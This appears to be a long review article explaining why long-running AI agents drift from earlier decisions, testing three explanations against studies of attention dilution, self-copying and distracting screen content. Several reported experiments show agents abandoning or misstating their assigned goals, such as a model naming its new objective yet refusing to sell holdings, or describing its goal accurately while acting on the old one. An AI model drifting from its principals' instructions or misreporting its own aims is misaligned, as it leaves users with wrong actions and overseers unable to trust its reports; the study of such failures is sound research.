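Under uniform attention, a prompt's share shrinks with an exponent of 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, every tenfold increase in distance cuts the difference to a quarter. Untrained networks with the same design had lower exponents, about 0.2 to 0.5, so training speeds up the forgetting.

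A bigger difference between the two prompts increased the prompt's initial influence, but that influence faded at almost the same rate. In the last layer of the smallest trained model, the exponent was 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences. A more emphatic rejection of supplier A might likewise start with more influence but lose it just as fast.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. It holds if attention scores stay within fixed bounds and the vectors entering each layer don't shrink towards zero. For a network of $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens,

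$$\delta(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the network. The $t$ in the denominator eventually outweighs the logarithm, so the direct influence of any prompt must vanish if the text goes on long enough.

The limit is informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained model, this gap was typically 17 or 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million. For a 30-token prompt, the limit is therefore uninformative until well past 300 million tokens, which is far beyond any practical length. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are measurements that the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts.

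Xiang then tested whether dilution causes the fading by adding a bonus, which grew with distance, to the attention scores of prompt tokens. Early in training, this almost completely stopped the decay. In a fully trained model, it lowered the last-layer exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, and tuning the bonus separately for each head brought the exponent to about zero. Applying the same bonus to the start of the text after the prompt instead lowered the exponent only to 0.53. The fading largely went away when Xiang removed the dilution, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

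At full strength, the intervention made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 16 percent. The version tuned for each head raised perplexity by at least 140 percent. A bonus of half the strength raised it by only 2.6 percent but left the exponent at 0.48.

The bonus also affected behaviour. Xiang told a small Qwen model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The bonus raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. But it also made a slightly larger Qwen model echo its instructions, and the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Much of this echoing occurred because Xiang forced the model to keep writing after its story was over, and in ordinary conversations it didn't persist into later turns. Still, too much attention to an old passage can distort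 what a model does next. An agent with a similar boost on its rejection of A might be slow to accept an express service that solves the delivery problem.

Attention weights were also a poor guide to how much of the prompt a model retained. After training, a lot of the weight went to the first token and to punctuation, which carried no information specific to the prompt. The attention shares in the supplier example, including the more realistic 1 percent, therefore only roughly indicate how much the note influences the agent.

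The second concerns text that models write themselves. When Xiang let them continue freely from a prompt, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text 512 tokens later with 81 to 84 percent accuracy, though details of the prompt were no longer detectable. The language persisted because each new sentence was in the same language as the one before. An agent's decision can persist in the same way if the agent keeps writing that A is too late, but a date it mentions only once, at step 12, is not reinforced this way.

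All of this evidence comes from text-only models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind current agents. Xiang's longest measurements covered 2,048 tokens, about the length of one screenshot. Nobody has shown that the power law holds from 1,000 to 96,000 tokens. If it did, a prompt's direct influence would fall by another factor of about 15 over that range.

### What the explanation predicts

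If distance is the problem, restating a decision near the point of choice should make the agent keep to it. Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, tested a version of this on text-only models solving mathematics, science and programming problems. They first inserted meaningless spacing between a model's key conclusions and its answer, increasing the distance by up to 40 percent. The attention score on the conclusions, before conversion into weights, fell by 19.2 percent in Qwen3-8B and 3.3 percent in Gemma-4-31B. Distance therefore has some effect beyond spreading attention over more tokens, but the size of that effect depends heavily on the model.

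Having the models restate their conclusions three times as they worked raised accuracy by an average of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 0.61 points for simply telling them to keep thinking. Restating helped, as the explanation predicts, but the gain was small, and the models were restating mathematical conclusions rather than decisions an agent might go back on. Experiments that give agents reminders test the explanation more directly.

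A second prediction is that irrelevant filler does as much harm as real history of the same length, because dilution depends on the number of tokens and not on their meaning. In another experiment by Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-8B assigned the correct answer to a mathematics problem an average probability of 0.387 when it was given only its conclusions. When the researchers put about 16,700 random tokens in front of the conclusions, the probability fell to 0.127. The conclusions were still right next to the answer, so distance can't have been responsible. Dilution could explain the drop, although the random tokens may also have confused the model in other ways. When the model's real reasoning replaced the random tokens, the probability was 0.545, so a long history can also help if it is relevant.

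The prediction does less well in agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how success declined as tasks grew from 2 to 32 steps. With an ordinary context, the odds of success fell by about 36 percent each time the number of steps doubled. With extra padding, they fell by about 33 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Padding lowered success overall, but its effect was no greater on long tasks than on short ones. Compressing the context made the decline steeper, at about 50 percent per doubling, although it ought to help if length is the problem.

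*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave text-only agents eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It obeyed most of the other bans much better, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Gamage attributes the failures to dilution, partly because they were more closely related to the number of tokens than to the number of turns.

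The padding results don't fit the distance explanation very well. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools made agents break more rules. If only the number of tokens mattered, neutral descriptions of similar length should have caused the same increase. They accounted for 38 percent of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, the only two models that Gamage tested this way. A separate filler-token experiment, which bears mainly on the copying explanation, also counts against distance.

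Mistral's behaviour is hard to explain by distance for another reason. One of the eight rules required an incident number in every reply, and Mistral included it in every run at every depth. That rule came from the same document as the ban on bullet points, so the two were almost equally far back. Gamage suggests that the model may have followed the incident-number rule by copying the number from its earlier replies. Copying could also explain the failures, because a bullet point that appears at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16.

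## Second explanation: the agent copies the pattern of its own past actions

If Mistral kept using bullet points because it could see its earlier ones, then the context's content matters more than its length. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text with bullet points usually continues with more of them. Much of an agent's context is a record of its own behaviour, so the most likely continuation is often to repeat that behaviour. On this explanation, the agent orders from supplier A at step 60 because it has opened the first result on the page many times, and the first result is now A.

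In an ordinary run, copying is hard to tell apart from distance because a longer history has both more tokens and more examples to copy. To separate the two, researchers have to change the history's content while keeping its length the same. Nearly all experiments that do this use text-only agents.

### An investment fund with two goals

Arike and colleagues ran the experiment that first pointed to copying as a cause of goal drift. Four models from 2024 each managed a simulated investment fund, with each step covering one quarter. Every quarter, the agent received a budget, some news, and growth forecasts for a handful of stocks. It could look up each company's carbon emissions before buying or selling. In one example, the polluting companies had growth forecasts of 8 to 11 percent and the clean ones less than 2 percent, so the agent had to choose between profit and lower emissions.

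In the hardest version, the agent's goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion. Nobody told it when that happened, so it had to keep checking. The researchers set the length of this first phase in advance and varied it from 2 to 64 quarters, with the longest averaging about 91,000 tokens. They also made sure that the phase ended with more than 95 percent of the portfolio in high-profit stocks. The agent then had ten quarters to do the opposite of what it had done so far.

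The drift score described earlier measures drift through actions, by comparing how the agent invests its budget in the run under test and in an undisturbed baseline run. A second score measures drift through inaction:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that conflict with the goal, in the run under test ($e$) and the baseline run ($b$). If the baseline agent ends with 5 percent of its portfolio in polluting companies and the tested agent ends with 45 percent, the inaction score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The same agent could score zero on actions if it spent all its new money correctly but never sold its old stocks.

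All four models drifted more after longer first phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, under the hardest conditions. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones as the first phase got longer.

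Agents did much better when their goal never changed. With a firmly worded goal, they showed little drift even when news articles and emails from investors pushed them away from it. Arike and colleagues suggest that such an agent can keep to its goal by repeating its first decisions, which were correct. If so, copying does harm only when the agent has to change what it is doing. About once every five quarters, the researchers told agents that no investments were available, partly to stop them from producing the same output every time.

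### Filler, noise and swapped histories

To test whether distance caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was substantially lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, and it rose only slightly with length. If distance were the cause, drift should have stayed about the same as with the original first phase.

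This is good evidence against distance as the main cause in that simulation, but it may not apply to screenshots. One token repeated thousands of times is probably easier to ignore than dozens of product pages full of names and prices. In the audio experiment described earlier, redundant tokens seemed mostly to take attention from one another. The filler also arrived in a single message, whereas Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt dropped mainly between turns. The longest filler matched a 32-quarter phase, about 39,000 tokens, less than half the distance in the supplier example.

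The next test kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence made of random strings. The context contained up to 32 quarters of these altered exchanges. Drift increased with the number of exchanges, as the copying explanation predicts.

However, an agent that copies gibberish can't call the tools for buying and selling, so it invests nothing and receives the maximum drift score even though it hasn't adopted a different goal. The noise test therefore shows that models copy the form of their earlier replies, but not that they copy a preference for polluting stocks.

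The statistical evidence is also weak. For each model, Arike and colleagues correlated drift in the noise test with drift in the original experiment across five phase lengths. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only one of the six they could calculate does (0.89, for GPT-4o's inaction score). All six are higher than the corresponding correlations for the filler test. But drift rose with phase length in both the noise test and the original experiment, which would by itself produce a correlation. The researchers call this result only suggestive.

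In the third test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took over after a first phase completed by the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better history than with its own at every phase length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to buy the wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own first phase. Most of the individual differences weren't significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they had.

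A swapped history contains the other model's reasoning as well as its trades. Arike and colleagues think Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies contained reasoning about the eventual goal that helped GPT-4o mini return to it. If so, the test measures the effect of a reminder more than it measures copying. They also recorded only one first phase per model and started all 20 runs from it, so anything unusual in that recording could affect every run.

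In a further test relevant to harness design, the researchers emptied the agent's context at the end of the first phase but kept its portfolio and instructions. Drift then did not increase significantly with phase length. This test can't distinguish copying from distance, because emptying the context removes both the old examples and the thousands of intervening tokens. It does show that the agents could deal with a portfolio full of the wrong stocks when they couldn't see how they had acquired them.

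### Newer models with an older model's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same text-only simulation. The agents had to maximise profits for 30 quarters while news and messages from investors urged them to protect the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift.

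The researchers then gave these models a recording of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them carry on for another ten. They used a score that can fall back to zero if the agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t}$$

At quarter $t$, the agent has $S_t$ in stocks that fit its goal and $M_t$ in stocks that don't, out of a total budget of $T_t$. With 70 percent of the budget in stocks that fit the goal and 30 percent in stocks that don't, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3.

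They also had GPT-4o mini complete the first phase, which had a temporary goal and lasted 32 quarters, and the first ten quarters of the second phase. A newer model then took over. The table compares the results with those of a test where they reversed the goal. "Thinking" marks a version that writes out extended reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift | Recovered after the goal switch | Adopted the reversed goal |
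|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Partly | Not consistently | Mostly |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Partly | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No |

GPT-5.1 was the most consistent. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same kind of pressure when they started fresh, but they generally drifted further from the goal after taking over. A model that keeps to its goal when it starts fresh may therefore abandon it after reading a bad history.

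But the recording may have persuaded these models, rather than simply giving them trades to copy. It also contained GPT-4o mini's justifications, such as the need to respond to environmental criticism. In this simulation, an agent that drifts also receives messages praising its new direction.

The goal-reversal test is less open to that objection. One model maximised profits for 15 quarters. Menon and colleagues then edited its original system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Outside pressure during those 15 quarters had favoured the environment, so the model's own replies had resisted arguments for its new goal. Menon and colleagues counted the new goal as adopted if average drift from the old one exceeded 0.8 over the last ten quarters.

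The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed consistently, as did Qwen3-235B. In one run, Claude kept ranking stocks by growth as though nothing had changed. In a similar run, the thinking version noticed the conflict, wrote "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and planned to sell its polluting stocks. This fits the copying explanation, since a model that reasons before acting can check a familiar action against its instructions. It isn't conclusive, because fifteen consistent quarters are also some evidence of what the fund's owners want. Menon and colleagues accept that a model may have kept the old goal deliberately.

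Another experiment tested whether the drifting models gave too little weight to system prompts. The system prompt set a goal, and the user asked for the opposite one. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the worst at resisting a bad history. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user here, although they had switched reliably in the reversal test. A general willingness to follow the system prompt therefore doesn't explain which models drift.

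The effect of a bad history also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents managed a hospital's emergency queue and were told to put insured patients first. Reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pushed them to rank patients by medical need instead. When newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted under this pressure, most returned to the assigned rule, and only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift.

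Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. It may also matter that patients leave the queue within a few steps, while a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. The supplier example is closer to the queue here, because rejecting A leaves nothing to undo. But a model may already tend to avoid ranking patients by insurance, so drift in the hospital may have causes that don't apply to buying equipment.

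### Naming the right goal and not acting on it

After a goal switch, several of the newer models usually identified the start of the second phase and spent their new money on the right stocks. They still drifted, because they kept their old stocks despite an instruction in the system prompt to use existing investments for the goal as well.

In one run that Menon and colleagues report, Qwen3-235B correctly wrote that maximising profit was now its only objective. It also correctly identified two holdings as severe underperformers and prime candidates for sale, but a few lines later it decided against selling because "I have no explicit sell orders or signals from the system".

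Arike and colleagues found a similar gap in an older model. At the end of a run with a 64-quarter first phase, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for its goal. It described both phases accurately, including the instruction to ignore growth and minimise emissions in the second, but then reported that it was picking stocks only for their financial returns. In another run, GPT-4o noticed that it should sell two heavily polluting stocks only after the researchers asked it to state its goal.

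Distance alone doesn't easily explain these cases, because the models could still report instructions from tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Copying explains them somewhat better. The agent had kept its old stocks every quarter, so keeping them again continued the pattern. But its purchases did change, so it was not just repeating all its past actions.

Some agents may also have misunderstood their instructions. Menon and colleagues tested this by comparing the original system prompt with a clearer one, which stated that the agent should sell existing investments if better ones were available. With the clearer prompt, GPT-5 mini went from partly to consistently following its goal. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Unclear instructions explain much of GPT-5 mini's drift, but not the other models' failures, which persisted with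 the clearer prompt.

In the supplier example, the agent might likewise write at step 60 that delivery by 14 March is essential and still order from supplier A. The statement would show that the agent remembered the deadline, but not that it had checked whether A could meet it.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

The earlier calculation of compounding errors assumed that an agent is equally reliable at every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this assumption on text-only models with a simple task. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

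The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The history was always the same length, so distance and dilution couldn't explain a difference in accuracy. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, which suggests that length has an effect of its own. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Making models larger had mostly removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but it had not solved copying.

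The models here copied something more abstract than a choice of supplier. Since the numbers kept changing, repeating an earlier answer wouldn't produce the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model with many errors in its history keeps making errors because that is the most likely continuation. An agent's error rate can therefore rise over a long run even if the agent never reverses a decision.

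Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training with rewards for correct answers may make these models less inclined to continue the text in their context. The models also don't receive their reasoning from previous turns, and they rarely refer back to their previous answers. A model keeping a running total can safely ignore old answers as long as it gets the latest total right. An agent that ignored its old answers could avoid repeating a mistake, but it could also overlook its reason for rejecting supplier A.

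To see whether something similar happens in more realistic tasks, the researchers read other people's notes on failed agent runs. They judged that roughly 20 percent of failures resembled this effect in GAIA (a set of research questions), 48 percent in ALFWorld (household tasks simulated in text), and 33 percent in WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are loose estimates, because the researchers looked for notes describing repeated mistakes, and an agent can repeat a mistake without copying it from its history.

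### Repeating one particular choice

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the supplier example: whether seeing the same wrong choice several times makes a model more likely to repeat it. They asked text-only models difficult science questions with four possible answers. Before the final attempt at each question, they inserted the same randomly chosen wrong answer 2, 5 or 10 times, as if the model had already given it. The table shows the percentage of the model's wrong final answers that matched the inserted one. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would be about 33 percent.

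| Model | Inserted twice | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 94 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 72 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 83 | 90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87 | 90 | 94 |

The larger models in the study had the same weakness as these small ones. When GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro saw inserted mistakes on problems about shapes, presented as their own earlier answers, their accuracy fell by 37 percent on average. In a separate analysis, a model's performance on a question without the inserted mistakes poorly predicted whether it would resist them.

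Models can also be influenced more by text presented as their own than by the same kind of text from the user. On controversial topics, 28 percent of answers switched sides when the opposite view appeared as the model's earlier reply, compared with 18 percent when the user expressed it. Models also copy earlier replies that contain no mistakes. Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct but unusual solution to each of five programming problems, presented as its own reply five times. For three of the problems, it then wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. Without the examples, it had written between 3 and 27 different programs for those problems.

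Nam and colleagues didn't test histories that contained a reason against the repeated answer. In the supplier example, the agent has written down that A delivers too late, and such a note could weaken the effect of its earlier clicks.

Training can reduce the problem to some extent. Small models trained on conversations with deliberately planted mistakes became much better at answering correctly after seeing such mistakes. However, the training didn't reliably help them correct their own errors over several attempts. Agents have to recover from their own errors, so the practical benefit for them is still uncertain.

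### What happens inside agents that copy

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of copying in the attention of text-only agents. They found that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a reply, it attends disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies.

As the history grew, the share of attention on the agent's earlier replies increased, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same. Dilution alone wouldn't produce this difference, because both kinds of text accumulate during the run. But Xiang's experiments showed that attention shares only roughly indicate what influences a model, so the agents' behaviour is better evidence.

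Wan and colleagues compared agents that kept their full history with agents that cleared all but the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. Over eight simulated environments, clearing raised the average score from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, from 48.3 to 59.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o mini. But in WebShop, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 45.5 to 39.8, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 23.3 to 44.4.

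Clearing the history removes examples but also shortens the context, so either change could explain these gains. A second experiment partly separates the two. The researchers trained models to prefer the actions they would choose with a short history over those they would choose with a long one. Qwen3-8B then scored 59.0 instead of 54.4 with its full history still in context, so the improvement can't come from a shorter context. But the same training didn't improve Llama 3.1 8B with a full history (47.9, compared with 48.3), so this experiment's evidence for copying comes from only one small model.

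### Games and screenshots

There is much less evidence from agents that see a screen. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. A game repeatedly offers the same places and choices, so this behavior is close to what the copying explanation predicts for an agent on a marketplace.

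The report calls the observation anecdotal. The agent also received information about the game as text, and in one part of the game it played about as well with all images removed. The case is therefore weak evidence about agents that depend on screenshots.

*CANDID* (2026) studied agents that work from screenshots, giving each agent zero, one or four of its past screenshots and replies. Agents got stuck repeating actions in nearly all settings, and they often carried on after receiving feedback that should have stopped them. Qwen3-VL was more prone to this than OpenCUA, which more often stopped too early. Copying may contribute to these loops but can't fully explain them, because they also occur when the agent receives no history. Loops can also arise when a button does nothing, because the model then receives the same screen that led it to click before.

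### What copying predicts about supplier A

If copying is the cause, an agent with more clicks on A in its history should be more likely to choose A again, even if the history is the same length. For example, an agent that opened A's page eight times to compare specifications before it found the delivery date should be more likely to return to A than the agent in the original example, which opened the page once. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of earlier clicks on an option that the agent later rejected, with either text or screenshots.

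In the original example, the agent spent the next forty-odd steps on other suppliers, so it has little reason to copy a preference for A in particular. It could still have picked up a habit of opening the first result. A researcher could test this by moving A to third place on the list at step 60. The agent should then choose whichever supplier is first if it is copying its earlier clicks by position, but still choose A if the "best value" label is responsible.

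A rejection can persist if the agent keeps repeating it, like the language in Xiang's experiment. But the note at step 12 is only one example, against dozens of steps in which the agent opened a page and moved on.

If the agent copies its own past actions, clearing its history should make it less likely to repeat its earlier clicks. A company could start a new session at step 59 with only the original instruction and the current screen. The agent would no longer see a pattern of opening the first result, but it would also no longer see any mention of 21 March, so it would have to reopen A's shipping details to learn that A delivers too late.

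## Third explanation: the current screen outweighs the earlier reasoning

Under this explanation, the agent chooses each action mainly from what it can currently see, and a results page shows options without the reasons against them. At step 60, supplier A's price, label and button are on the screen, but the late delivery date is two clicks away. The note from step 12 may still be in the context, and the agent might repeat it correctly if asked, but the note affects the click less than the page does. Replacing the current screenshot $o_t$ would change the action a lot, while deleting the note from the history $h_t$ would change it very little.

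Some dependence on the screen is unavoidable, because only the current screenshot shows where the buttons are. Training may increase this dependence. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested six phone agents on recorded tasks by comparing each proposed action with the recorded one. One of them, AgentCPM-GUI, receives the instruction and the current screenshot but no history. It matched the recording in 76.3 percent of steps on one dataset and 91.2 percent on another, more than any of the other five, all of which receive some history. Its training on Chinese apps probably helped with the second dataset. But if an agent can get most steps right from the screen alone, training on such steps does little to teach it to use its history.

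### Distracting content on a single screen

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, ran one of the first systematic tests of whether ordinary screen content leads agents away from their goal. They divided everything on a screen into two parts:

$$s_t = (\{c_t^{use}\}, \{c_t^{dist}\})$$

The first part helps with the user's goal. The second part, such as a coupon offer that appears while the agent is looking for the news, is irrelevant to that goal and may suggest another one. The researchers built 1,198 screens with both parts. The screens showed pop-up boxes in a web shop, search results with one fake entry, product recommendations with one invented product, or chat windows in which other people's messages suggested an action.

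The agent received a goal and one screenshot and had to give the next action. An action counted as gold if it served the goal, distracted if it followed the irrelevant content (such as accepting a pop-up's offer instead of closing it), and invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen. The table shows the percentage of each, averaged over the four scenarios, and the distracted percentage for product recommendations alone. The published rows don't all add up to 100.

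| Model | Gold | Distracted | Invalid | Distracted, product recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4V | 67.8 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 10.2 |
| CogAgent | 53.3 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4V | 36.7 | 28.4 | 35.2 | 18.8 |
| SeeClick | 31.8 | 6.8 | 47.5 | 13.1 |

An agent can have a low distraction rate without keeping to its goal. SeeClick, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, had the lowest rate in the table, but nearly half of its actions were invalid, which left it fewer chances to click the wrong button.

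Ma and colleagues then made the screens easier to read by adding a written list of the available actions. On the pop-up screens, GPT-4o's invalid actions fell from 6.8 to 0.9 percent, but its distracted actions rose from 6.5 to 26.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's distracted actions rose from 11.9 to 21.7 percent. Both models accepted pop-up offers more often with the list, so misreading the screen can't have been the main reason they accepted them. GLM-4V, however, became far less distracted by fake search results when given the list.

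These models are now old, and the screens differ from the supplier example. Ma and colleagues define a distraction as content that is irrelevant to the user's goal. Supplier A's listing would count as useful content by this definition, even though ordering from A is a mistake, because A sells the equipment the company wants at the lowest price and the user did ask for a good price.

### Pop-ups and interruptions in newer tests

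Later results depend heavily on how the agent receives the distraction. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saved agents' full input, including the instruction and history, just before a risky decision and asked various models for the next action. Another model judged whether each action was faithful to that input. With pop-ups, 11 of the 13 models listed acted unfaithfully in at most 2.1 percent of cases, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8.2 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 15.0 percent.

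Here, however, the models saw the pop-ups as text, in a written description of the interface called an accessibility tree, with no screenshot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why their models resisted pop-ups better than models in earlier tests with images. The input format may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because Ma and colleagues found that adding text could make distraction worse.

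The same benchmark allows a rough comparison with copying. When the history contained repeated actions that weren't working, the models acted unfaithfully in 21 to 59 percent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 34.5 percent of these cases and in none of the pop-up cases. The two groups of cases may not be equally hard, but these text-based agents had much more trouble with a bad history than with a distracting page.

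In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on complete tasks. They ran seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, both with clean interfaces and with one of 42 kinds of ordinary interference, such as promotional overlays, slow loading and misleading labels. The agent built on Anthropic's computer-use tool ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six ran on GPT-5.5. Each agent had three attempts at a task, each limited to ten steps, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

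All seven agents did worse with interference. The best, Self-Operating Computer, chooses where to click from screenshots, and its score fell from 85.6 to 71.4 percent. The weakest phone agent's score fell from 40.0 to 8.6 percent. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6 percent of runs without interference and 78.6 percent of runs with it. The problem therefore persists in recent models, even in very short tasks.

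But most of this damage has little to do with tempting options. Interference with timing, such as delays and interruptions, cut success by 35.3 percent relative to clean runs, misleading or contradictory content by 26.7 percent, and changes in how the page looked by 16.0 percent. Clicking before a page has loaded, for example, doesn't require a tempting option. Wu and colleagues also found that agents took quite different routes through noisy tasks even when they succeeded. Two runs under identical conditions can also differ, so the interference may explain only part of this variation.

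A milder test produced a much smaller effect. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added one brief interruption, such as a notification or a dialog box, to each of 300 desktop tasks from OSWorld. With eight attempts of up to 15 steps each, the screenshot agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 22.7 percent of the tasks without interruptions and 20.3 percent with them. The difference, about seven tasks, could easily be due to chance.

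Another way to look for distraction is to remove parts of the input and see whether the agent improves. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents*, did this with a phone agent that receives screenshots, video, sound and its action history. In 90.1 percent of steps, removing at least one kind of input raised the probability of the correct action. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. If removing each of four inputs were equally likely to help or hurt, at least one removal would help in $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94 percent, of steps.

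In the same work, the element the agent needs takes up a median of only 0.87 percent of the screen. But when Zhang and colleagues tried three published methods that crop the screenshot or break it into elements, the rate of exactly correct actions fell by an average of 28 percent in relative terms. The agent apparently needs the surrounding page to work out where to click or what to type.

People can also deliberately plant misleading content on a page, as in the prompt injection mentioned earlier, but the supplier example doesn't depend on anyone intending to mislead the agent.

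### Rankings, labels and prices

Experiments with shopping agents come closer to the supplier example, because every option on the page is a product the user might want. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and buys one product. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, as well as which products carried labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". This let them separate the effect of a label or position from the quality of the product.

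They estimated a utility $U_j$ for each product $j$, built up from its position, labels, price and so on. The probability of the agent choosing it is then

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

Being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's utility for Claude Sonnet 4, which made the model $e^{1.224} \approx 3.4$ times as likely to choose it as an otherwise identical product directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

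The models' column preferences differed. These estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner about 37 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 13 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 about 12 percent. A random choice would land on it 12.5 percent of the time. Supplier A's first place would therefore help it with all three models in a vertical list, but in a grid it might help only with GPT-4.1. These preferences can also change quickly, as when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

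The models tended to choose products with the "Overall Pick" label and avoid those marked "Sponsored". A "best value" label is more like "Overall Pick", so it would probably attract them too. Price also affects agents' choices, sometimes more than it should. In the consumer-choice experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents responded to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges, often 3 to 10 times as strongly as people facing the same choices. When ratings were equal, agents almost always chose by price. Price alone would therefore strongly pull an agent comparing similar suppliers towards A, even without a label.

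Allouah and colleagues also found that telling the agent to ignore position made little difference to its position bias, so a written instruction failed to cancel an effect of the page. But strong position effects also appeared when the agent received the products as a text-only ranked list, so the effect doesn't come from how models process images. If the third explanation is right, it probably applies to whatever the agent has just received, whether a screenshot or text.

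The other result is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. When the user named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always bought the one product that matched. They could ignore position and the rest of the page when the instruction determined the choice and the page showed which product met it. In the supplier example, the instruction still contains the deadline, but the results page doesn't show whether A can meet it. This suggests that the page's influence is most dangerous when the page lacks the deciding fact.

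### When images and text disagree

The agent's rejection of A is text, and the results page is an image. If models generally gave more weight to images than to text, that would support the third explanation. Researchers test this by giving a model a picture and a passage that contradict each other.

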